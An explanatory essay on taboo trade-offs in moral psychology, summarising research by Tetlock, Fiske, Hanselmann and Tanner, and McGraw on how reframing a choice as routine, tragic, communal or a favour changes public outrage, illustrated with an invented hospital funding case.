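# How Rhetorical Reframing Makes Taboo Trade-offs Acceptable

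## What is a taboo trade-off, and how does it differ from a tragic or a routine one?

In moral psychology, a taboo trade-off is a choice that gives up something people hold sacred, such as a human life, for something ordinary, such as money. Such choices tend to make people angry. Yet Philip Tetlock (2003) reported in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with the same choice once somebody presents it as a routine matter or a tragic dilemma.

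*Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) describes the manager of a global company that a human rights organisation has criticised for poor working conditions. The manager can improve those conditions or invest in new production facilities that would make the company more competitive. Many people would think it wrong even to hesitate. Another manager, whose company has equally poor working conditions, has to choose between improving them and cleaning up severe pollution, for which the company has also been widely criticised. Either choice leaves something morally important undone, so hesitating seems conscientious.

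### Sacred and secular values

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Common examples are life, health, justice, honour and nature. Sacred values need not be religious, and the paper lists racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy alongside faith in God. A secular value is an ordinary good, such as money or convenience, that people trade freely.

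A taboo trade-off gives up a sacred value for a secular one, as when a manager leaves workers in danger to pay for a new production line. A tragic trade-off gives up one sacred value for another, such as safety at work for a clean environment. A routine trade-off gives up one secular value for another, as when a job-seeker accepts a longer commute for a higher salary.

A sacred value is defined by what a community declares, but people may act differently. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's actual choices can belie the claim that a value has infinite weight. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) goes further, arguing that most of the research took place in low-stakes settings and that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can make unlimited sacrifices for every sacred cause. Sacredness is also a matter of degree when researchers measure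 it. Hanselmann and Tanner asked students how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements expressing a refusal to trade a value away. In their first experiment, flood protection for a village averaged 4.77, clearly above the 3.14 for a facelift of the village square but well below the maximum.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explain why a price offends in some settings and not others. They use Alan Fiske's theory that people organise social life through four types of relationship: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. In communal sharing, members of a group, such as a family, share benefits and duties without keeping count. In market pricing, people weigh unlike things against each other by price or some other ratio. A trade-off becomes taboo when somebody values a thing from one type of relationship by the rules of another. People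 usually react worst when market pricing is applied to things that belong to communal sharing. Applying communal sharing to things that are normally priced disturbs them less, and may even seem kind. Cultures differ over which things belong to which type of relationship, so a trade-off that is taboo in one society can be ordinary commerce in another.

### Why comparing can itself be an offence

Some comparisons are merely difficult. Shoppers may struggle to rank apples against oranges, but they manage it without shame. Fiske and Tetlock argue that the resistance to pricing a child or a friendship runs deeper, and they draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's concept of constitutive incommensurability. Two values are incommensurable in this sense when people believe that weighing one against the other undermines it, or, as Fiske and Tetlock write, that "to compare is to destroy." On this view,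 a parent who works out what a child is worth in dollars has already failed as a parent, whatever the figure.

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, thinks Raz claims too much. She imagines a billionaire offering her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. According to Raz, a real friend refuses, takes offence, and must also believe that friendship and money cannot be compared. Chang grants the refusal and the offence for the sake of argument but disputes the required belief. She argues that someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar is surely still a friend, and that a person who had never considered the question could not discover, by answering it, that none of her past friendships were real. Chang does agree that being willing to sell a friendship for a dollar would show that a person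 does not know what friendship is.

If Chang is right, the damage comes from the readiness to trade and not from the comparison alone. This objection need not undermine the psychological research, which depends only on how observers react. Observers may condemn a comparison because they take it as a sign of readiness to trade, even if the comparison has harmed nothing.

Raz also noticed that many people who would refuse cash to drop a friend will move far away for a better-paid job and let the friendship lapse. Similarly, many who would refuse a lump sum for exposure to a known carcinogen accept a higher wage for work that involves the same exposure. Raz's explanation, as Chang presents it, is that the direct sale symbolises disrespect, whereas the job is one part of a whole pattern of life. This bears on reframing because the form of an exchange determines whether it offends, even when people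 give up and gain much the same things.

### Moral outrage and moral cleansing

Tetlock and colleagues use the term moral outrage for a reaction that combines harsh judgements of the offender's character, anger and contempt, and a wish to shun or punish. The punishment can extend to people who tolerate the offence in others. Moral cleansing is an act that reaffirms the threatened value, such as volunteering for a cause that defends it. The researchers predicted that a person might feel the need for cleansing after only thinking about a taboo trade-off.

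Their Experiment 1 compared taboo trades with routine ones. Between 1991 and 1994 they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political organisations and selected those with consistent views: 12 libertarians, 34 liberals, 30 conservatives and 14 Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, including food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including human organs, votes, adoption rights for orphans and someone to serve one's prison sentence. On an index built from 7-point ratings, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones.

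Whether a trade counts as taboo depends partly on who is judging it. The twelve libertarians showed hardly any outrage at trades that offended every other group. That sample is too small to establish the size of the gap, but the direction fits a philosophy that lets adults exchange whatever they agree to exchange. In written comments, they directed their anger at "moral busy bodies", whom they accused of inventing harms to third parties to justify regulation. The socialists objected even to routine trades more than the other groups did, and liberals disliked the sale of medical and legal services more than conservatives did.

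The researchers also measured cleansing by asking each student to help campaign against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the buying and selling of adoption rights. Half the students received the request before they read the list of trades and half afterwards. Liberals who had already read the list were more willing to help (5.68 against 4.35 on a 7-point scale), and so were conservatives (5.46 against 4.48). The order made no difference to libertarians, who were unwilling either way, or to socialists, who were willing either way. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that thinking about the trades may have left people feeling tainted, or that the list may have made the political threat seem more real. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

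### The hospital administrator

Experiment 2 compared taboo trade-offs with tragic ones. The 228 participants read about Robert, the director of health care management at a major hospital, who has to decide how to use scarce resources. The researchers varied three features of the story, with two options each (a 2 × 2 × 2 design), and each participant read one of the eight versions.

The researchers first varied the type of trade-off. In the taboo versions, Robert can either spend $1 million to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy who needs a liver transplant, or spend the money on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to recruit talented doctors. In the tragic versions, only one liver is available, and Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. The researchers also varied whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly or found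 it very difficult and made it only after much thought, and whether he saved Johnny or chose the alternative. Participants rated the decision on 7-point scales, and the researchers combined ratings such as bad, immoral, unfair and disgusting into an outrage score. The table gives the averages.

| | Taboo: Johnny or $1 million | Tragic: Johnny or another child |
|---|---|---|
| Robert saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
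| Robert chose the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Robert decided quickly and easily | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Robert decided slowly and with difficulty | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Johnny goes without his transplant whenever Robert takes the alternative, but participants were far more outraged at Robert when the alternative was saving the hospital money than when it was saving another boy. Part of this gap may arise because one child goes without a liver whatever Robert does in the tragic versions, whereas in the taboo versions he could have saved the only child mentioned.

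The results on deliberation are harder to explain in this way. Thinking for a long time made Robert look worse when he was weighing a life against money, but better when he was weighing one life against another. Outrage was lowest (1.51) when he quickly chose Johnny over the money and highest (5.71) when he agonised and then chose the hospital. Even when he saved Johnny, he drew more criticism if he had agonised first than if he had decided at once. Observers seemed to think worse of Robert's character when he thought for a long time about a child's dollar value, but to see long thought about two children as respect for what was at stake. Slow decisions were always difficult ones too, so the experiment cannot show whether the time taken or the felt difficulty mattered more.

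Punishment ratings followed a similar pattern. Participants were somewhat readier to dismiss Robert, punish him or end a friendship with him in the taboo versions (3.01 against 2.67), though this overall difference only just reached statistical significance. They were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading a taboo version (4.88 against 4.06). Their willingness stayed high even when Robert had thought about the money for a long time before saving Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that readers sensed a close call and feared that the next decision would go the other way.

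Observers therefore blame or credit the same conduct depending on how they categorize the choice, so anyone who has to defend a choice has a motive to change its category. People in Robert's position cannot simply avoid such choices, because resources are scarce. Fiske and Tetlock note that officials whose jobs force these decisions on them tend to delay, pass the decision to someone else or obscure what they are trading. Officials can also present the choice as tragic, as routine business or as service to another sacred value. In Robert's case, better equipment and better doctors also save patients, so a director who said that the million dollars would keep other children alive would be describing the same budget, but listeners would hear something much closer to a trade of one life against another.

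### When people face the choice themselves

The hospital experiment measured how observers judge someone else, while Hanselmann and Tanner put participants in the decision-maker's place. In their first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich each read one taboo, one tragic and one routine scenario. In one of the taboo scenarios, the participant was president of the local authority in a badly flooded village and had to choose between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square.

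Participants found taboo choices the easiest, though slightly more unpleasant than routine ones. Difficulty averaged 2.34 out of 7 for taboo trade-offs, 2.89 for routine ones and 5.25 for tragic ones. Negative emotion averaged 3.28 for taboo choices, 2.90 for routine ones and 4.75 for tragic ones. A second experiment, with 130 students and a better measure of difficulty, produced the same order of difficulty. Tragic choices again felt worst, but the emotional difference between taboo and routine choices was too small to be statistically reliable. Emotions were mild in both experiments, and the researchers suspect that their scenarios were not vivid enough.

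Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a rule of thumb. When only one option involves such a value, that value is reason enough to choose it. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman makes the same point in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* with everyday examples, such as people who do not drink and so never have to ask whether they have had enough.

This matters for reframing because the rule doesn't settle a choice between two sacred options. The students' choices fit that account. On a scale from 1 (clear preference for the first option) to 7 (clear preference for the second), the average for the flooded village was 1.26, almost unanimous support for flood protection. In the tragic scenario on the same topic, the average was 3.71, close to the midpoint. Hanselmann and Tanner did not test this difference, since their hypotheses concerned difficulty and emotion, but it suggests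 that a person who comes to see a taboo choice as tragic can no longer use the rule to refuse and has to weigh the options.

### Changing the category and disputing the value

Reframing means describing the same choice in a way that puts it in another category, without arguing that a sacred value is mistaken. A libertarian who defends the sale of votes or organs disputes the value openly, arguing that these things deserve no special protection from the market and that his listeners should stop believing they do. Someone who reframes the choice doesn't challenge the belief. Robert's defender can agree that no sum of money equals a child's life, and then say that the hospital's budget was more than money. Sloman, drawing on the anthropologist Scott Atran's work on violent conflicts, makes the same distinction when he writes that reframing sacred values, as opposed to rejecting them, can sometimes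 reduce conflict.

A speaker who openly attacks a sacred value has to change what people believe, and risks outrage. In Experiment 1, participants rated how cruel, irrational or crazy a person would have to be to permit each trade, and most judged the taboo trades harshly. A speaker who redescribes the trade only has to change how listeners see that particular choice, so listeners can accept it and still sincerely believe that life has no price.

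## In what ways can the same trade-off be redescribed?

People judge an act partly by the relationship in which they think it takes place. Fiske and Tetlock illustrate this with meals. A man who asked his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner would hurt her, and a restaurant manager would object if he tried to pay with a hug. A guest at a colleague's house owes the colleague a dinner in return, but a guest at a state dinner should not invite the president back. The food could be the same each time. Anyone who can persuade people that a different relationship applies can therefore change their verdict on the same conduct.

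Speakers can redescribe the same trade-off in many ways. Fiske and Tetlock argue that people settle unfamiliar cases by comparing them with familiar ones, and that any case resembles a great many others in some respect. But some resemblances are far more obvious than others, so a speaker can't make every comparison convincing.

Listeners may also want a different description. In the introduction to his 2003 review, quoted in Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock*, Tetlock lists goods that societies call priceless but have to ration: medical care, legal representation, endangered species and civil liberties. He calls this conflict "excruciating". In the review, which is the standard statement of the theory, he writes that people often accept a description of a taboo trade-off as routine or tragic instead. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, study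 appeals to community and also discuss payments presented as favours between friends. They expect listeners to be receptive because taboo trade-offs are unpleasant to think about and most people accept a justification unless they have a reason to examine it.

### One refusal, announced bluntly

An invented case shows what each description does. A public health service has declined to pay $1 million to treat Maya, a six-year-old with a rare blood disease. Her doctors think the treatment would give her a 50% chance of survival, and she will die without it. The service compared the treatment with other uses of the money, as it does for every expensive request. It will spend the million on nurses for its newborn intensive-care unit, where doctors expect the extra staff to save five babies this year. The service could have asked the health ministry for emergency money, but it didn't. Maya's parents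 have raised funds for the hospital for years. The service has paid them $50,000 towards nursing her at home, on condition that they drop their appeal.

The director has to announce the decision, and the bluntest way to do so would be this:

> We could have tried to save Maya for $1 million. We kept the money, and we paid her parents $50,000 to drop their appeal.

Every word of the director's description is true, and it describes two taboo trade-offs. One gives up a child's chance of life in exchange for money, and the other gives up her parents' right to appeal in exchange for money.

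### Calling the choice routine

> After a standard analysis of costs and benefits, the service will not commission this intervention in the current financial year.

In Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, the psychologist Adam Waytz describes this tactic as talking about "costs and benefits" and "analysis" instead of sacred values and money. He suggests that the vague language hides what would otherwise provoke emotion. Listeners now picture an office applying a procedure rather than a child and a sum of money, and they expect an office to weigh one expense against another. Fiske and Tetlock make the related point that people who take a practice for granted don't feel they are choosing between obligations, even when following it means making that choice every day.

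The director's sentence implies that somebody counted the benefits, but listeners can't tell what those benefits were, who received them, or how fully anyone compared them with the costs. *Horseshoe theory meets cost benefit analysis horseshoe wins* (2026) discusses a recent dispute of this kind. The US government had decided to stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in the air. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objected that this appeared to ignore a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Michigan v. EPA*. In that case, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency that considers a regulation's benefits must also consider its costs, and vice versa. When officials put a dollar value only on the costs, readers who see the word "analysis" may assume a fuller comparison than the officials made.

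### Calling the choice tragic

> We had $1 million, which was enough either to give Maya an even chance of life or to pay for nurses in the newborn unit, but not both. We expect the nurses to save five babies this year. After weeks of discussion, we chose the babies.

The director says that lives were at stake on the other side and that nothing else was possible. The tragic version of the hospital experiment included both claims. Waytz gives an example that relies mostly on necessity. He writes that people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when they hear that this is the only way to save lives, because the sale then looks like an exchange of one sacred value for another.

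The listener now believes that somebody will lose out no matter what the director decides, so her refusal no longer suggests that she thinks little of Maya's life. In the hospital experiment, people judged Robert more harshly for thinking a long time in the taboo versions, but more favourably in the tragic ones. The "weeks of discussion" should therefore help the director here, although the same phrase would probably have made her blunt announcement sound worse.

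The claim of necessity is the weaker of the two because the service never asked the ministry for emergency money. A listener who learned this might still think the newborn unit deserved the million, but would no longer believe the service had exhausted its options.

### Presenting the choice as service to the community

> This service belongs to all of us, and every family has the same claim on it. Our decision keeps faith with them all.

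In this version the director presents the refusal as loyalty to another sacred value, the equal claim of every family, and invites listeners to see themselves as members of the community she is protecting. She does not admit that something sacred has been lost, as a speaker who calls a choice tragic does.

McGraw and colleagues call a defence communal when it draws on the norms of communal sharing, whereas a market justification draws on price, supply and demand, or profit. Businesses also use communal language, and the researchers cite the insurance slogan "Like a good neighbor, State Farm is there".

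Communal language probably suits some organisations better than others. McGraw and colleagues surveyed 20 people before one of their studies. All of them thought a church should set its priorities by cooperation and relationship-building, but only 15% thought a credit union should. The researchers argue that people hold health care to a similar standard, because many believe patients should receive care according to need, not ability to pay. This makes communal language natural for Maya's health service. It also helps to explain the anger at the blunt announcement, because people who expect an organisation to care for them are more offended when they find it making decisions based on money.

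### Presenting a payment as a favour

> Maya's parents have been friends of this hospital for years. Friends look after each other, so we have given them $50,000 to help with nursing at home.

This description suits the second trade-off, the payment for dropping the appeal. McGraw and colleagues give the example of President Bill Clinton's administration, which let major campaign donors spend a night in the Lincoln Bedroom at the White House. The public was outraged to learn of this. The researchers say the administration effectively justified its favours by appealing to reciprocity, presenting Clinton as a friend returning a favour to friends.

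Fiske and Tetlock's account of relationships suggests why this could work. Besides communal sharing and market pricing, they describe authority ranking, in which people defer to those above them, and equality matching, in which people take turns and return like for like, as when neighbours babysit for each other. They propose that most cultures roughly rank the four types morally, from communal sharing at the top through authority ranking and equality matching to market pricing. A trade-off offends more the further down this order it moves something. Selling access to a president moves a matter of authority two steps down, to the market, and Americans tend to call that corrupt. Granting access to return a friend's favour moves it only one step, which may seem improper but rarely evil.

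The order of events also matters. Fiske and Tetlock point out that a person may buy a birthday present to give away but may not sell one she has received. Similarly, people who love someone have a duty to support them financially, but nobody owes love to a person who has paid for it. A favour therefore has to begin with the friendship, which is why the director mentions the parents' years of support before the $50,000.

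Describing a trade as an exchange between friends does not always make it acceptable. Fiske and Tetlock think most Americans and Europeans would still find it clearly wrong to swap an eye for a kidney, or to do a professional favour in return for sex, even though no money changes hands.

### Relabelling and informative redescription

The table compares the director's five announcements with the facts of the case.

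| Announcement | Facts she adds to the blunt version | Relevant facts she leaves out | Words that merely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | None (starting point) | Maya's odds, the newborn unit, the ministry's emergency money | None |
| Routine | The service compared costs and benefits | Maya, the price, the newborn unit, the emergency money, the payment to her parents | "Tried to save Maya" becomes "this intervention"; "kept the money" becomes "will not commission" |
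| Tragic | Maya's odds, the newborn unit, the five babies, the weeks of discussion | The emergency money, the payment to her parents | "Kept the money" becomes "chose the babies" |
| Community | None | Maya, the price, the newborn unit, the emergency money, the payment to her parents | "Kept the money" becomes "keeps faith with them all" |
| Favour | The parents' years of support, the use of the $50,000 | The refusal, the $1 million, the condition that the parents drop their appeal | "Paid" becomes "given"; the parents become "friends" |

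Relabelling is reframing that changes only the words. The announcement about community is the clearest case. Listeners who accept it know nothing more about where the million dollars went, and they are no longer thinking about Maya. Informative redescription adds a true and relevant fact. The director does this when she mentions the newborn unit, because people who judged her harshly for keeping the money may have assumed it would save nobody.

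The same kind of description can be informative from one speaker and empty from another. If the director had spoken only of "an agonising choice" and not mentioned the babies, she would have been relabelling. Her announcement about community would become informative if she could truthfully add that the service had refused the same treatment to three other children last year. A single announcement can also mix good information with bad. In her tragic one, she names five real beneficiaries and then claims that there was no other way.

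A fact has to be relevant as well as true. The parents did raise money for the hospital, but that has no bearing on whether the $50,000 bought their silence. The condition attached to the payment does bear on this, and the director leaves it out. In the routine announcement, listeners learn very little from hearing that the service carried out an analysis unless they also hear what it compared.

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine a listener who already knows every relevant fact of the case. If a new description changes her verdict, the wording must be responsible, because she has learned nothing new. A listener who changes his mind on learning about the newborn unit is responding to the fact itself if he would have done so however plainly somebody told him.

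Fiske and Tetlock report a 1995 study by Lerner, Newman and Tetlock on markets in organs and adoptions. The researchers suspected that liberals objected to these markets partly because they feared that poor people would accept deals out of desperation. Outrage fell slightly when the researchers assured participants that everyone involved was reasonably well-off. This assurance gave participants a new fact rather than a new name for the sale, and it removed only one of the grounds for objecting.

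Advocates can also answer an objection by changing the trade itself. Fiske and Tetlock mention school vouchers that carry extra money for children who are harder to teach. Adding that money changes the policy as well as its description. Whether a redescription is informative or only a new label doesn't settle whether the speaker is being fair, since carefully chosen true facts can still mislead.

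### Keeping the trade-off out of sight

Officials often try to stop the public from noticing that they have made a trade-off. Fiske and Tetlock think secrecy is the most workable defence. Few people know which committees decide who receives a donated organ or how much to spend on making cars, planes and workplaces safer, and these committees rarely explain in their brief public statements how they weigh one value against another.

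Officials also hide trade-offs behind vague appeals to values that everyone shares. One of Fiske and Tetlock's examples is OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, whose defenders might declare that it "would never put a price tag on life". In practice, Fiske and Tetlock write, the agency accepts some deaths at work to reduce the burden of regulation on business. Another example is a central bank that promises long-term prosperity but is prepared to give up jobs now to contain inflation later. They add that these policies may well be right, and claim only that officials do not like to admit the trade-offs.

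Secrecy rarely lasts in a democracy, because some group eventually decides that it has lost out and demands an explanation. Fiske and Tetlock expect officials then to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. They suggest that explaining the trade-off honestly is probably the least effective way to avoid blame.

None of these tactics is strictly reframing. Reframing a choice offers listeners another category for it, which they can accept or reject, whereas concealment leaves them nothing to categorise. Delay and referral change when the choice is made and who answers for it, but not how anyone sees it.

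In practice the tactics overlap. The director's routine announcement puts the decision in a new category and also conceals the child. An appeal to shared values is a smokescreen if she uses it to deny that the service gave anything up, but it is reframing if she admits the refusal and explains which value it served. Referral can also make a decision easier to describe as routine, since a technical agency's decision sounds more like procedure than a politician's.

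Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied delay and referral in a simulation. Participants acted as US Food and Drug Administration regulators and decided either whether to allow an anticlotting drug called Carozile onto the market or whether to let it stay there. Depending on the case, the drug's side effects would kill 0, 100 or 300 people, and it would save 300, 600 or 900. Nobody could know in advance who would live or die. Some participants decided anonymously, while others expected to answer publicly for their decision.

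Participants accepted the drug more readily when it carried less risk and more benefit. They were warier of risk when they were publicly accountable or when the drug was not yet on the market. When accountable participants had to decide whether to allow a drug onto the market that would kill some people but save many more, they often postponed the decision for a year, the longest delay available. They did this even though the researchers had told them there was almost no chance of finding a drug without side effects in that time. Many accountable participants also referred the decision to a fictitious Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis when given that option.

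Careless thinking does not explain these results, because accountable participants who faced these choices reasoned in more complex ways. Fiske and Tetlock add that the most complex thinkers were particularly uncomfortable with both approving and rejecting the drug. Tetlock and Boettger propose that two pressures reinforced each other. People generally feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and accountable people also want to avoid blame from those who lose. They caution against simply calling the result a bias, because a choice that looks irrational by one ethical or political standard can be reasonable by another.

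Since the drug would save some people and lead to the deaths of others, this was already a tragic trade-off, not a taboo one. The director may therefore still want to delay her decision or refer it to someone else after she has persuaded everyone, including herself, that she is choosing between Maya and the babies. However, the participants were playing a role and had no real patients or voters to fear. The study shows how people behave when they expect to have to justify a hard choice, but it did not test whether describing the choice differently would have made it easier.

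### The opponent's reply

Opponents can also do the reverse and describe a tragic or routine decision as taboo. Fiske and Tetlock think that politicians out of office are well placed to do this, because they can criticise how the government allocates scarce resources without having to make those decisions themselves. Such politicians accuse the government of trading "blood for oil, lives for money", or democratic rights for administrative convenience. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* suggests that they will always find something to criticise, because high stakes force governments to set implicit prices, which expose them to political blame.

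Critics can also rename a decision or tell the public something that the director preferred to omit. An opponent of the health service might say that she "put a price on Maya's life". If she has already explained about the newborn unit, this accusation works only if it makes listeners forget the five babies. They are then left with something like her blunt announcement, which sounds like the plain truth but leaves out what the money was for. The opponent might also reveal that the service never asked the ministry for emergency money or that it paid the parents to drop their appeal.

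Critics have a further advantage. Fiske and Tetlock observe that people who lose from a decision generally complain more loudly than those who gain applaud it, at least when the losers know who they are. Maya's parents know exactly what the service refused them, while the parents of the five babies will probably never learn that the extra nurses saved their children, and so have no reason to defend the director.

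Fiske and Tetlock expect parties that have recently held power, and hope to hold it again, to soften their attacks on methods they have used or may need. Rival parties may even tacitly agree to hand the most painful trade-offs to courts, regulators and special commissions. Fiske and Tetlock give the example of the commission that the US Congress created to decide which military bases to close. The closures imposed heavy losses on particular districts for the benefit of the whole country.

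## Do experiments show that redescription lowers outrage?

Psychologists have tested whether redescription lowers outrage mostly by giving different people different descriptions of the same transaction and comparing their reactions. McGraw and Tetlock (2005), in *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*, reported four studies of how people judge exchanges that violate the norms of a relationship, and McGraw and colleagues added seven more in 2012. A well-chosen description usually made people less upset, often by about one point on a seven-point scale. But it did not help with every audience or product, and in one study the benefit disappeared when people had first been thinking about how to persuade someone.

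### A roommate's offer and a president's favours

In Study 3 of the 2005 paper, participants considered a request from a roommate who offered an open payment, a return in kind as between equals, or a disguised payment. In *The Price of Friendship*, a critical commentary on the paper, Johar points out that the open payment confused participants more than the other offers did, yet they were as willing to accept it as the return in kind. They found the disguised payment more acceptable than either.

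This is a mixed result for the theory. Roommates usually take turns doing each other favours, so on Fiske and Tetlock's account the return in kind should have seemed the most natural offer, but it did no better than cash. Johar thinks people find an open payment strange but would take it anyway. She also wonders whether a close friend would need the payment disguised, since friends may overlook small breaches of the rules.

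Study 4 dealt with the favours that President Clinton did for his campaign donors. Participants thought about their attitude to Clinton before reading about the favours and the explanation that he was returning a kindness to friends. Among those who disliked him, the explanation reduced neither outrage nor the wish to punish. Johar notes that the study doesn't show whether these participants ignored the explanation, disbelieved it, or believed it but thought it a poor excuse. A speaker would need to respond differently in each case, because repeating an explanation may help if people overlooked it but not if they found it insufficient. Johar also suspects that the order of the materials mattered, since people who have just thought about their dislike are more likely to judge by it.

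### Outsourced prayer

In their 2012 paper on organisations, McGraw and colleagues first tested what people object to when a church behaves like a business. They asked 32 undergraduates to rate how acceptable nine ways of attracting members would be for either a church or a credit union. A rebranding plan scored 5.53 for the credit union and 3.47 for the church, while free child care scored well for both (5.67 and 5.82). In a follow-up with 53 undergraduates, the rebranding plan bothered people more than the child care did (4.21 against 2.21 on a 7-point scale), and they were less willing to join a church that adopted it.

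Rebranding and child care are different acts, so these ratings show only which acts offend. To test redescription, the researchers had to keep the act the same and vary what people heard about it. They used a practice from the Catholic Church. Catholics can ask a priest to dedicate a Mass to someone who has died or is ill, and they customarily give about $20. Some American churches receive more requests than their priests can meet, so they have sent requests to priests in India, who receive part of the donation.

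In Study 2, 101 undergraduates read about this practice. One group read nothing more. Another also read a market justification, which described the practice as "matching supply and demand in the market for prayer services". The third read a communal justification, that everyone belongs to God's community and it does not matter to God who says the Mass. Participants then rated how bothersome and how unjustified the practice was, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a distress score.

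The table shows average distress in this experiment and in the later ones that compared justifications. Scores run from 1 (least distress) to 7 (most).

| What participants judged | Participants | No justification | Market justification | Communal justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced prayer | 101 students | 4.00 | 3.78 | 2.81 |
| Outsourced prayer, light mental load | 193 students, with the row below | not tested | 3.69 | 3.08 |
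| Outsourced prayer, heavy mental load | | not tested | 4.13 | 2.63 |
| Price rise for a drug | 242 adults, with the row below | not tested | 5.56 | 4.61 |
| Price rise for software | | not tested | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| Price rise for a cholesterol drug | 237 students, with the row below | not tested | 4.53 | 3.47 |
| Price rise for a wrinkle drug | | not tested | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Price rise for a drug, after a neutral task | 158 adults, with the row below | not tested | 5.86 | 4.97 |
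| Price rise for a drug, after a persuasion task | | not tested | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The communal justification lowered distress by more than a point compared with no justification, while the market justification made no reliable difference. McGraw and colleagues included the market version partly because Ellen Langer and her co-workers had found in 1978 that people sometimes accept even an empty reason, so any justification might have calmed readers. The market version was also the closest thing in these experiments to calling a taboo trade-off routine, and that tactic failed for a church.

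All three groups had read that the practice helped both churches, so the group given no justification already knew the main practical argument for it. That group's score of 4.00 was exactly neutral, so the communal justification moved people from indifference, not outrage, to mild acceptance.

Study 3 tested whether people have to think a justification through before it works. The researchers gave 193 undergraduates an eight-digit number to occupy their minds. Some got a single digit repeated eight times, which is easy to remember, and others got a string of different digits. Participants then read a shorter account of the practice with either the communal or the market justification, and rated how outrageous, distressing and infuriating they found it.

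The gap in distress between the two justifications was 0.61 points under the light mental load and 1.50 under the heavy one. The heavier load lowered distress over the communal version by 0.45 and raised distress over the market version by 0.44. McGraw and colleagues had expected something like this, because in their view doubting a justification takes effort. A busy listener is calmed by "God's community" or upset by "revenue" without asking whether the description is fair. If that is right, careful attention should weaken the effect of both descriptions.

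The researchers also ran a pilot with 106 people and asked how often they attended religious services. Those who attended regularly or occasionally responded more to the communal justification than those who rarely or never did. Attendance made no difference to the effect of the market justification. McGraw and colleagues suggest that sympathisers want to believe the organisation and give its reasons extra weight, while critics look for objections. The result for Clinton's opponents fits this explanation, although the two studies covered very different topics.

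### The price of medicine

Drug companies are a harder test, because people know they exist to make money. When Abbott Laboratories raised the price of one drug by 400%, doctors called for a boycott. The company fended it off by explaining that it needed the money for research. Genentech charged $100,000 for its cancer drug Avastin. An executive said the price reflected the value of innovation and new therapies, and the public responded harshly. These two cases differ in too many ways to prove anything about wording, but they gave the researchers the idea for an experiment.

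The researchers again began by surveying what people expect. Of 1,975 adults, 86% thought companies should price medicine according to need, and 56% thought so for software. The researchers then asked 89 undergraduates to judge marketing strategies for a drug company or a software company. "Value-based pricing", which means charging what the product is worth to the customer, was rated less acceptable for the drug company (3.86 out of 7) than for the software company (4.87). A programme of lower prices for poor customers was rated more acceptable for the drug company (5.91) than for the software company (5.26). In a further survey, 863 adults read about a drug company that was considering one of these two strategies. Value-based pricing bothered them far more than the programme of lower prices did (4.97 against 2.65), and those who read about it said they would be more likely to complain about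 the company to friends and to ask their doctors for generic drugs.

In Study 5, 242 adults read about a small company that had lost $50 million developing a new product and was considering raising the price of a popular one to recover the money. Depending on the version, the company made either drugs or software, and its stated reason was either to continue "ground-breaking research" that would benefit everyone or to continue making record-breaking profits that would benefit investors. Participants rated whether the price rise was fair and whether they supported it.

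The communal reason lowered disapproval of the drug company from 5.56 to 4.61, about the same level as for the software company, where the reason made no difference. The researchers conclude that communal language helps only where people think communal rules ought to apply. People don't expect a software company to put the community first, so it hasn't broken a rule that the communal reason could excuse.

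Study 6 made the comparison within the drug industry. The researchers had asked 81 undergraduates how companies should price two kinds of drug, and 62% chose patients' needs and means as the basis for pricing a cholesterol drug, compared with 28% for a wrinkle drug. Another 237 undergraduates then read that a large company was considering raising the price of one of these drugs after losing $50 million on a different drug. The communal reason reduced distress by about a point for the cholesterol drug but had no effect for the wrinkle drug, whose price rise did not upset people much in the first place.

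This pattern makes it less likely that talk of benefiting everyone lowers outrage only by making a company sound warm and likeable. If that were the only reason, the same words should have helped the software company too. McGraw and colleagues make this argument themselves, but concede that it only partly rules out the warmth explanation.

### When people are thinking about persuasion

Study 7 repeated the drug company story with 158 adults, after a writing task that the researchers presented as a separate study. Half listed ways to persuade a busy friend to give up most of a weekend to help them with work. The other half listed ways to avoid disturbing a friend who was working. The persuasion task was meant to activate persuasion knowledge, a listener's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them.

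After the neutral task, the communal reason again caused less distress than the market reason, by 0.89 points. After the persuasion task, this gap disappeared. Distress over the communal reason rose by 0.32, as it would if people had seen through it, but distress over the market reason also fell by 0.65. McGraw and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about motives give the company some credit for admitting that it wants profits. They did not ask participants how honest the company seemed, so this is a guess.

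The task removed the advantage of one description over the other without making people angrier overall, and everybody ended up about equally dissatisfied. If a speaker such as Maya's director faces an audience that suspects a sales pitch, appealing to the community may not help, while a blunt financial explanation may anger them less. McGraw and colleagues wondered whether a mixture of the two would do better. They quote Billy Tauzin, then president of the drug industry's lobbying organisation, who admitted that the industry was a business but called it one "OF people working FOR people". They left such statements for others to test.

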